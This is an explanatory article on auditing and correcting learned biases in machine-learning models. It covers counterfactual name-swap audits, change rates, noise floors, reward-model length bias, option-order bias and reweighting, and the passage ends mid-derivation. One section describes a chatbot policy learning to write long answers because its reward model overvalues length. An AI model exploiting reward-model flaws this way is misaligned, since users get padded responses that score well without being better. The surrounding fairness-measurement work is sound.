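# Does fixing a learned bias remove the dependency or reverse it?

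## What a learned dependency is and how a correction can end

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, and they often learn to respond to things that should make no difference. Developers can try to correct this by changing the training data, penalising the unwanted response during training, editing the model's internals, or adjusting the scores the model learns from. A correction sometimes removes the unwanted response, but it can also leave part of it in place, reverse it, or shift it to somewhere the developers did not test.

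Hiring is a simple example. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Fourteen language models then decided whether to give each applicant a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, said yes 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, did so 3.01 points more often for the Black names.

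Two companies built those models from different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one correction. Gao and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with changes in how developers tune models after their initial training. Still, it raises the question of whether a model stops responding to the name when developers fix a bias like this, or starts responding in the other direction.

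### Cues, dependencies and mitigations

A *cue* is a feature of the input or output that should not affect the model's decision or score, such as a name on a résumé, the position of an option in a list, or the length of an answer. A *dependency* is a change in the decision or score that results from changing only the cue. A *mitigation* is any change to data, training, model internals, rewards or prompts that developers make to remove a dependency.

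The "should" in the first definition is a human judgement. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) leaves the analyst to decide what should not matter in each application. A standard example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) is a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The model should ignore the water behind a bird if the task is to recognise the bird, but if the task is to sort birds by habitat, it should use the background and ignore the plumage.

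A model has a learned dependency on an input when changing that input alone changes its prediction. A correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a dependency, because a model can in principle train on correlated data without picking up the correlation. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not change the light. A model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night sky might still do quite well, and it would have a dependency on the brightness reading.

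A model often picks up a bias in its training data. Amazon's experimental recruiting engine, for example, learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and came to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters).

To find a dependency, then, an auditor has to intervene on the cue. Two inputs that differ only in the cue form a *counterfactual pair*. Veitch and colleagues write the requirement as an equation. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been with the cue set to z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* if

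f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′, on essentially every input. This is a stricter demand than equal averages. Two groups of real applicants may get different average scores from a model that ignores names entirely, because their résumés differ in other ways. They may also get equal averages from a model with a strong name effect, if some other difference happens to offset it.

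### Encoding a cue and using it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, controlled by numbers called *weights*. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The intermediate numbers the network computes for each input are its *activations*, and the activations at a given stage make up the network's *internal representation* of that input.

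Researchers can check whether a representation contains a cue by training a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict, say, the applicant's gender from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes gender in some form but may not use it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a representation can carry information left over from earlier steps that no later step reads. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) reserves "use" for cases in which intervening on the property changes the distribution of the model's outputs, which is also the test for a dependency. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar findings from human vision, where researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

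*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) comes close to showing this gap in hiring, where language models could infer an applicant's background but their scores hardly changed with it. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés with no names or nationalities and with identical language skills. Résumés built on the same base text differed only in a closing passage on community work and interests, which in most versions hinted at one of five ethnocultural backgrounds. Nine models identified the intended background about 76 per cent of the time, and every time when the hints were explicit. When they scored the same résumés against a job description, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was less than 0.13 points out of 100. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because most of the models shortlisted everyone and the scores bunched together. Chen and Xiao consider these measures too coarse to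 detect a faint effect.

The opposite inference is just as risky. If a developer erases the direction in the representation from which a probe reads gender, and the model's decisions stay the same, the model may never have used gender. But it may also hold a second copy of the information or reach the same decision by another route, as Barez and colleagues warn.

### What can become of the coefficient

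A toy model makes the possible results of a correction easier to tell apart. Suppose a screening model computes

score = a × merit + b × cue

where merit runs from 0 to 10 and the cue is 1 for names typical of group A and 0 for names typical of group B. Swapping the name on a résumé changes the score by exactly b. The average of that change over many counterfactual pairs is the *signed effect*. Let a be 10 and b be 4, so that an applicant with a merit of 7 gets 74 points under an A name and 70 under a B name. No large model works out its scores this simply, but the outcomes carry over.

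| Outcome | After the correction | Scores at merit 7, A name and B name |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | b = 1 | 71 and 70 |
| Removed | b = 0 | 70 and 70 |
| Reversed | b = −3 | 67 and 70 |
| Zero on average | b = 4 for half the jobs, −4 for the other half | 74 and 70, or 66 and 70 |
| Hidden | b = 0 for the names in the audit, 4 for other names | 70 and 70 in the audit, 74 and 70 outside it |
| Moved to another cue | b = 0, but a second cue now adds 3 points | 70 and 70 if only the name changes |

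A bad estimate is enough to cause a *reversal*. If the name gives A applicants a bonus of four points, but a developer measures it as seven on data where the effect happened to be larger, subtracting seven points from every A applicant will turn the bonus into a penalty of three. This is an *overshoot*, a correction larger than the one needed to bring the signed effect to zero.

An average signed effect near zero can hide a dependency, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model scored otherwise comparable résumés out of 100. Black candidates averaged only 0.074 points less than white candidates, but Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, while Black women scored about 0.156 points above white women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers'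 own summary, suggests that developers' debiasing may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others, though they did not test that explanation.

Opposite changes do not cancel out in the *change rate*, the share of cases in which the decision changes when the cue changes. In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model from OpenAI, had a racial gap of 0.14 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But only the White name got a yes in 871 pairs, and only the Black name did in 904. The name therefore changed the decision in 1,775 pairs, a change rate of 7.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear racial gap. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's changes may come from particular names rather than from the race they signal, since each pair swaps one specific name for another.

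It is debatable how bad this is compared with a consistent tilt. *JobFair* (2024), a framework for testing gender bias in hiring, separates "level bias", which consistently disadvantages one group, from "spread bias", which makes results more variable, and ranks level bias as more severe. That seems right in terms of harm to groups, but a model with only spread bias still responds to the cue, so the dependency remains.

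A *hidden dependency* is one that a given audit no longer detects but that a different cue, a new probe or further training reveals. The table shows the simplest case, in which the correction covers only the names the auditor tried.

*Relocation* means that suppressing one cue makes the model rely more on another. Suppose the second cue is membership of a certain sports club, which four in five A applicants list and one in five B applicants do. If the model adds three points for the club, A applicants score 1.8 points higher on average than equally qualified B applicants, and swapping names will never reveal it. If the past ratings in the training data favoured group A, any feature that predicts group membership helps the model reproduce them. Amazon's engineers edited their programs to be neutral to the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said the software might still find other discriminatory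 ways to sort candidates. Disparities may arise even if the model never had the original cue. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model has no access to race but still produces racial disparities, because it predicts default from where applicants shop, bank and live.

### Reversal and deliberate tilts

With b at −3, the name still moves the score by three points, nearly as much as before, but in the opposite direction. The correction therefore failed to remove the dependency, even for someone who prefers the new direction. Gao and colleagues take the same view of their own results. They reject both the older pro-White gap and its reversal because they think a screener should treat applicants equally regardless of race. A developer who aimed for zero and got −3 also does not have the effect under control, and has little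 reason to expect −3 on the next set of jobs.

Some people want algorithms to favour disadvantaged groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) treats nondiscrimination and help for disadvantaged groups as separate goals, and notes that people disagree over whether they are compatible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call algorithms that give such help "affirmative" in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). Advocates of these algorithms argue that society is structurally unjust, so an algorithm that treats everyone alike passes the injustice on. They think designers should counteract it, for instance by lowering the risk scores of groups that police have historically targeted too heavily. This position roughly matches the "anti-subordination" view in American constitutional law, which condemns racial classifications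 that deepen group hierarchy but not those meant to undo it. Banks and colleagues trace how the Supreme Court has abandoned that distinction in favour of colourblindness.

The public is also split. In two experiments with 1,193 participants, Lima and colleagues found that people broadly approved of algorithms that ignore group membership and broadly rejected those that favour the historically privileged, but disagreed about affirmative algorithms, which favour the historically disadvantaged. In hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. For bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the racial majority.

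We can judge a correction without settling any of this. Removal aims for b = 0, while a deliberate tilt aims for some other value, which its designers should choose, state and defend. An auditor can then check whether the model reaches that value. An accidental b = −3 meets neither standard. Using group labels does not by itself make a correction a tilt. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, argues that courts should ask whether a race-aware method of reducing bias discriminates at all before they require it to meet the test for affirmative action.

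### Whether zero is the right target

In hiring, zero dependence on names is a sensible goal even if names predict something in a dataset, because equal treatment rules out using them that way. The right goal is harder to set for other cues, and the main example is the length of an answer.

Length matters because of how developers train chatbots. They first build a *reward model*, which scores responses. They usually train it on people's choices between two answers, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The chatbot, called the *policy* in this setting, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model overvalues long answers, the policy learns to write long answers.

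Longer answers are sometimes better. A worked solution takes more words than a guess, so a reward model whose scores don't depend on length at all could lose a real, if imperfect, sign of quality. In the toy model, if "merit" captures only part of quality and length carries some of the rest, the most accurate score has a b above zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) covers this possibility under overcorrection, which it defines as a fall in the true quality of the policy's responses without a shift to another unwanted feature. One cause is a correction that is too strong, which a developer can fix by scaling it down. The other is a correction that removes the informative part of the feature, which scaling generally does not fix. A correction can therefore bring b to exactly zero and still be an overcorrection in this sense.

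A better target holds quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer. To pass, a model had to prefer the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded. It did not have to be completely indifferent to length. Several recent reward models failed by penalising the padded version, after their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

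An auditor can test for name bias by swapping the names and expecting the model's output not to change. To test for length bias, the auditor first needs to match the two answers in correctness, because a difference in quality may well make a sound reward model look biased.

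## How counterfactual audits measure a dependency

A counterfactual audit runs a model on many counterfactual pairs and counts how often the output changes and in which direction. The idea goes back to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), who in *Counterfactual Fairness* called a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This comparison also changes everything that group membership causes. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a car insurer charges more for red cars, a driver's race affects the price, even though the insurer never asks about it.

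Audits of language models usually make a smaller change. They replace only the words that signal the group, so the car in the example would stay red. This shows whether the model responds to those words, but not whether it responds to anything else correlated with group membership.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) introduced a version of the idea for identity words in text. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) did the same for people's names in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. The toxicity classifier they tested scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

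### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses a cue, such as race, and a way to express it, such as a name or an explicit description. A name may also suggest age or class, or have an effect of its own. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore used two names per group, which lets the auditor separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group.

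The auditor then needs base texts. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online collections. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. Searching for comments that already contained names would have skewed the sample towards whatever people write about those public figures.

The two versions of a case in a pair must differ only in the attribute being tested. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests medical AI agents, models that work through a patient's case in several steps. It keeps the patient's story the same and changes only one line, which describes the patient's race, sex, age, insurance and English proficiency. That line has the same grammar and number of words in every version. In an earlier design, the line for patients with limited English also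 had a different form, so a changed decision could have come from either the patient's English proficiency or the form of the line.

The right answer must also stay the same after the swap. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get different sentiment scores. Changing an identity word can also change the right answer, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may well become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power". A model should score such pairs differently, so the auditor should leave them out.

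Finally, the auditor runs both versions under the same settings, saves the raw outputs and converts each one to a decision or a score. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so the pain audit used the same random seed for both versions in each pair.

### Signed effect, change rate and McNemar's test

Suppose a screening model says yes or no to each version of a résumé, and the auditor has n pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the group A name gets a yes, and c the number in which only the group B name does. (Here b is a count, not the coefficient in the toy model.) Then

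signed effect = (b − c) / n

change rate = (b + c) / n

If b = 80 and c = 20 in 1,000 pairs, the signed effect is 6 percentage points in favour of group A, and the change rate is 10 per cent.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between b and c. It uses only the 100 pairs in which the two names got different decisions. If the name made no difference to the probability of a yes, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 20 would be about one in a billion. For large counts, auditors can use the approximation (b − c)² / (b + c), which is 36 here. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

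Now suppose the developer tries three different fixes and repeats the audit after each.

| | b | c | Signed effect | Change rate | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 80 | 20 | +6.0 points | 10% | about 0.000000001 |
| Reweighted data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| Stronger reweighting | 20 | 80 | −6.0 points | 10% | about 0.000000001 |
| New training pairs | 3 | 2 | +0.1 points | 0.5% | 1 |

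The labels are only for illustration. At 50/50, the name changes as many decisions as before, but the result looks perfect if judged by the signed effect alone, which is zero. At 20/80, the dependency has reversed at full strength. Only the 3/2 result removes most of the dependency, with the name changing 5 decisions in 1,000 instead of 100.

McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 for both 50/50 and 3/2, because a high p-value here means that the changes are balanced, even if there are many of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the signed effect does differ, running from about −2 to +2 points at 50/50 and from about −0.3 to +0.5 at 3/2. To claim that an effect is practically zero, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks the effect against a margin stated in advance.

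Both measures work for scores as well as decisions. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with names and calculated the average change in score for each name, a signed measure, and the range of scores across all the names, an unsigned one. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names for the same comment averaged 0.107, so the signed averages understate how much names mattered in individual comments.

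Scores can also show an effect that decisions do not. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B short biographies and had it choose between "professor" and "nurse". Swapping the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift that chance could not plausibly explain. The log-odds varied so much between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. Even a small shift could matter if an employer used such scores to rank candidates.

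### The noise floor

If the model samples its answers, chance alone could explain the 50/50 result. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a chatbot usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it may accept a résumé on one run and reject it on the next. The *noise floor* is the share of decisions that change when the auditor submits the same input twice. If the floor is 10 per cent, an auditor should expect a 50/50 result from a model that ignores names.

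Suppose the model says yes to a particular résumé with probability p under an A name and q under a B name. Two runs under the A name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under the B name disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run under each name gives a disagreement with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this is the average of the two floors plus the square of the effect:

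p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Squaring the gap makes real effects hard to see. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the gap is ten points, which would be a serious bias. The two floors are 48 and 50 per cent, so the expected change rate is their average, 49 per cent, plus the squared gap of 1 point, or 50 per cent. An auditor who measured the floor only under the B name would also get 50 per cent and might conclude that the name had no effect. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the change rate is 26 per cent, which is below the B-name floor of 32 per cent.

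Random changes make the signed effect less precise but do not inflate it, because they go both ways and cancel on average. For the same reason, McNemar's test remains valid with a single run per name.

To estimate the floor, the auditor repeats identical queries. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times, which gives 45 pairs of runs per case. If the agent prescribes an opioid in three of the ten runs, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, and the floor for that case is 47 per cent. Across all cases and six kinds of decision, the floor for their main agent was 8.7 per cent. It ranged from 2.2 per cent for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The figures for single decisions are rough because there were only 16 cases. Most of the variation came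 from a few borderline cases, and the decision was the same in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

The overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent across six models, with no clear relation to size or developer, so an auditor can't use one model's floor for another. The floor also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Using this setting eliminated the disagreements for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and cut them by 89 per cent for the fourth. But a model on a commercial server still produced disagreements in 22 of 960 comparisons, probably because the server processes requests in groups, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

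Another option is to take the majority of five runs, which removed 39 per cent of the main agent's floor. But both methods change the system under test. If an employer runs a screening tool at a higher temperature, an audit at temperature zero doesn't test the tool as the employer uses it. A developer could also lower the change rate between two audits by lowering the temperature, without retraining the model.

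With repeated runs under both names, the auditor can rearrange the equation and subtract the average floor from the change rate to estimate the average squared effect. If the change rate is 9 per cent and the floor is 8 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent corresponds to a typical effect of ten percentage points per résumé. Because squared effects can't cancel out, this method also detects effects that favour group A for some jobs and group B for others. It takes many runs, because a difference of one percentage point between two noisy rates is easy to miss.

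Sometimes the noise between repeated runs is too small to matter. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning the audit with new seeds changed 0.52 per cent of 1.19 million decisions, and no more than 4.2 per cent for any one model. Swapping the order of the answer options changed 38 to 73 per cent of answers on some of the same models. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports a 15-point effect on medical triage choices, compared with a drift of 1.1 points between identical runs.

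Repeating identical queries may still give too low a baseline, because every swap changes the wording as well as the cue. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers on 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answers on 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They also tested two Llama models on medical triage, with swaps of gender and of writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and swap, the swap's effect exceeded the noise from repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the swap does. On one triage question, the change rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

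This doesn't show that the models ignore gender, because their answers did change when only the gendered words changed. A changed diagnosis matters just as much to the patient even if a neutral rewording could also have changed it. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the models are not *especially* sensitive to gender. Their paraphrases may also have shifted the meaning slightly, which would make a real effect harder to detect. An effect that consistently favours one gender is better evidence of a dependency, since there is no obvious reason why a neutral rewording would do so.

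### Imperfect rewrites

To audit a reward model for cues such as length or cheerfulness, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, because swapping a single word can't make it longer or more cheerful. The rewrite tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, the score difference between the original and the rewrite combines the effect of the cue with the effect of the corrections.

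Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. The first rewrite changes the cue, for instance from positive to negative sentiment, and the second changes it back. The auditor then sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites. Both have passed through the rewriter, so neither has typos. Let R(y) be the score of an answer y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite that sets the cue to w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For an answer that originally had the cue, the estimated effect is

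R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If an answer lacked the feature, the audit first adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The average estimate for these answers can differ from the average for answers that had the feature, because adding a feature may not raise the score by as much as removing it lowers the score.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a cue that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the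 whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the cue. Length could easily violate the first assumption. If lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to drop them, the two rewrites also differ in those facts, and the method counts their value as an effect of length.

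On real reward models, double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from a plain comparison of long and short answers. This suggests that some reported length bias reflects other differences between the answers. NCSOFT's reward model was meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had improved less on length than the plain comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

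As with length, zero may not be the right target for other cues of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to build pairs for five features, then collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each. The reward models tested preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people often preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of cases. For vague answers and for jargon, they disagreed in more than half.

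### Option order in multiple-choice tests

Some cues have more than two values, such as the position of an option in a multiple-choice question. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) studied this cue in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, using 41 checkpoints (released versions of models) and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. To avoid sampling noise, they took the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

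One question was which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations, which was correct only when "heat" was option A. Ok and colleagues count this as a flip because the chosen option changed even though the letter did not. Their *flip rate* is the share of questions whose chosen option changes anywhere in the rotation, so it extends the change rate from pairs to a full set of orders.

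Many earlier studies reported only how unevenly a model's answers fell across the letters. One such measure is the *pooled SD*, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The same calculation on the flipping questions alone gives the *positional skew*. Ok and colleagues prove that

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

If the model picks the same option every time a question is asked, that option appears under each letter once, so the question adds equally to every letter's share of the answers. Only flipping questions, where the model's choice of option changes, can make the shares uneven. Let F be the flip rate and g the share of the flipping questions' answers that land on A. With four options, A's share of all answers is (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g, which differs from ¼ by F × (g − ¼). The same holds for every other letter, so the standard deviation of the letter shares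 over all questions is F times their standard deviation over the flipping questions.

Very different models can therefore have the same pooled SD. If one model flips on 20 per cent of questions and always picks A on those, its skew is 0.433 and its pooled SD is 0.2 × 0.433 = 0.087. Another model might flip on 80 per cent of questions, with about 44 per cent of its answers to those being A and the rest spread evenly across the other options. Its skew is 0.108, and its pooled SD is also 0.8 × 0.108 = 0.087. The pooled SD can be zero while many questions flip, if some lean towards A and others towards D, much like the 50/50 result in the résumé example.

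Ok and colleagues used this to compare two kinds of correction. *Prior correction* estimates the model's general preference for each letter and divides the letter's probability by it. They tested two versions of it, PriDe and batch calibration. The *reversal product* gives the model each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows the average results on questions with at least three options. More negative numbers in the first two columns mean larger falls. The placement range is how much accuracy varies with the correct option's letter.

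| Correction | Change in log flip rate | Change in log skew | Placement range, points | Change in accuracy, points | Change in consistently wrong answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 0.00 | −0.38 | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −0.03 | −0.50 | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −0.54 | −0.28 | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −0.54 | −0.47 | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

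PriDe lowered the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Reordering the options still changed the answer to about as many questions as before, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. The pooled SD fell, so a study that reported only that number would have recorded a large improvement. Accuracy did depend much less on the position of the correct option, but reordering still reversed the ranking of two models in 15.4 per cent of comparisons, the same as with no correction.

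The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and brought those ranking reversals down to 10.6 per cent. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a steady preference for early letters but not a preference for A and D over B and C. This helps explain why the skew fell only partly, and why running PriDe first lowered it further.

Flips fell partly because the model began giving the same wrong answer in every rotation of some questions. The share of such questions rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. In about nine out of ten of the new cases, the model had already been choosing that wrong option more often than any other. The correction made those answers independent of position, as intended, but it did not make them right. An audit that reports the change rate should therefore report accuracy too.

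### Stereotype scores and the ideal of 50 per cent

Research on debiasing language models often uses a *stereotype score*. The auditor takes two versions of a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys", and checks which one the model gives the higher probability. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped version is more probable. An unbiased model should score 50, according to *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

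A model would score about 50 if it had no consistent preference, or if it strongly preferred the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half. Opposite preferences cancel, as they do in the signed effect. The score also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

Corrections often push the score past 50. Xu and colleagues' editing method lowered the gender score of the model Mistral-7B from 70.19 to 46.24. The new score is much closer to 50, but it means the edited model preferred the anti-stereotyped version in most pairs. Scores are usually judged only by their distance from 50, so a small reversal counts as just as good as a remaining bias of the same size.

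A single score can leave out a lot about a model's bias, as tests of the small model TinyBERT show. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts about gender and race to train TinyBERT to make the same predictions for different demographic groups. Its overall score on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs about nine kinds of social bias, fell from 58.16 to 46.22.

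| Pairs in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.16 | 46.22 |
| Labelled "stereotype" | 58.39 | 43.75 |
| Labelled "anti-stereotype" | 57.34 | 61.29 |
| Race | 68.22 | 45.74 |
| Gender | 50.76 | 48.09 |
| Religion | 31.43 | 33.33 |
| Sexual orientation | 47.62 | 65.48 |

CrowS-Pairs labels each pair by whether its writer set out to express a stereotype or to contradict one. Before the correction, TinyBERT scored 7 to 8 points above 50 on both kinds. Afterwards it scored about 6 points below 50 on the stereotype pairs and 11 above on the anti-stereotype pairs. Lan and colleagues regard the rise on the anti-stereotype pairs as expected, and as beneficial because the overall score moved from 8.2 points away from 50 to 3.8. But that improvement is largely due to the two kinds of pair now falling on opposite sides of 50, so their deviations partly cancel. The average distance from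 50, measured separately for each kind, fell only from about 8.2 to 7.0. This average gives the stereotype pairs about six times the weight of the others, a ratio inferred from the overall scores.

The category scores show a similar pattern, which the overall score of 46.22 does not reveal. The score for race crossed 50, and the score for sexual orientation, which the training had not targeted, rose from slightly below 50 to well above it. The score for religion stayed near 33.

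Some benchmarks can't detect a reversal. *BIASFREEBENCH* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that can't be answered from the text. In one, a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model is asked who is productive. The Bias-Free Score is the percentage of answers that are not stereotyped, so naming the wheelchair user and saying that there is not enough information both count as bias-free. A model that always named the wheelchair user would get a perfect score, even though disability would determine its answer.

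## Reweighting examples and adding counterfactual ones

A model can learn to depend on a cue that usually accompanied the right answer in its training data. To correct this, developers can give the exceptions more weight during training or add examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Both methods can go too far and reverse the dependency. For reweighting, a short calculation gives the point where the reversal begins.

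### The weight that brings the cue to zero

Suppose a screening model learns from past hiring decisions that favoured group A. In 90 per cent of the examples, the name agrees with the decision, meaning that an A name got a yes or a B name got a no. In the other 10 per cent, it disagrees. Let p be the share that agree. The developer gives each disagreeing example a weight of w, so an error on it counts w times as much during training.

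If the model sees only the name, the best it can do is match the weighted frequencies in the data. The agreeing examples have a total weight of p and the disagreeing ones a total weight of (1 − p)w. The odds that the decision agrees with the name are therefore p to (1 − p)w, and the logarithm of these odds is

L = ln(p / ((1 − p)w))

When L is positive, the model favours A names, as the past decisions did. When L is negative, it favours B names. For p = 0.9:

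| w | L | Probability of a yes, A name | Probability of a yes, B name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | −0.80 | 31% | 69% |
| 81 | −2.20 | 10% | 90% |

The dependency disappears at w = p/(1 − p), which is 9 here. At a weight of 20, it is reversed, with a little over a third of its original strength, and at 81 it is reversed at full strength.

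The right weight is easy to get wrong when disagreeing examples are rare. It is 49 if p is 0.98 and 99 if p is 0.99. A developer who estimates p at 0.99 when it is 0.98 will set w to 99 and get an L of −0.70.

The formula assumes the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. It also assumes that yes and no are equally common, that the name agrees with both equally often, and that training reaches the minimum of the weighted loss. Large neural networks can break the last assumption. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, all the errors are close to zero, and multiplying some of them by nine makes little difference. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) deals with such networks, which have more capacity than they need to fit their data.

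### Cues that go along with real merit

The model would normally take the applicant's merit as input as well as the name. The formula still holds if merit is unrelated to the name among applicants who got the same decision. If they are related, the dependency on the name reaches zero at a different point.

Take a model that sees both and trains on unweighted data. Suppose an A name adds β to its log-odds of a yes and a B name subtracts β, whatever the applicant's merit. Now look at the A applicants at one level of merit. The ones who got a no are the disagreeing examples, so the weighting multiplies them by w and divides the odds of a yes by w. For B applicants the disagreeing examples are the ones who got a yes, so the odds are multiplied by w instead. The name's contribution after reweighting is therefore

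β − ln w

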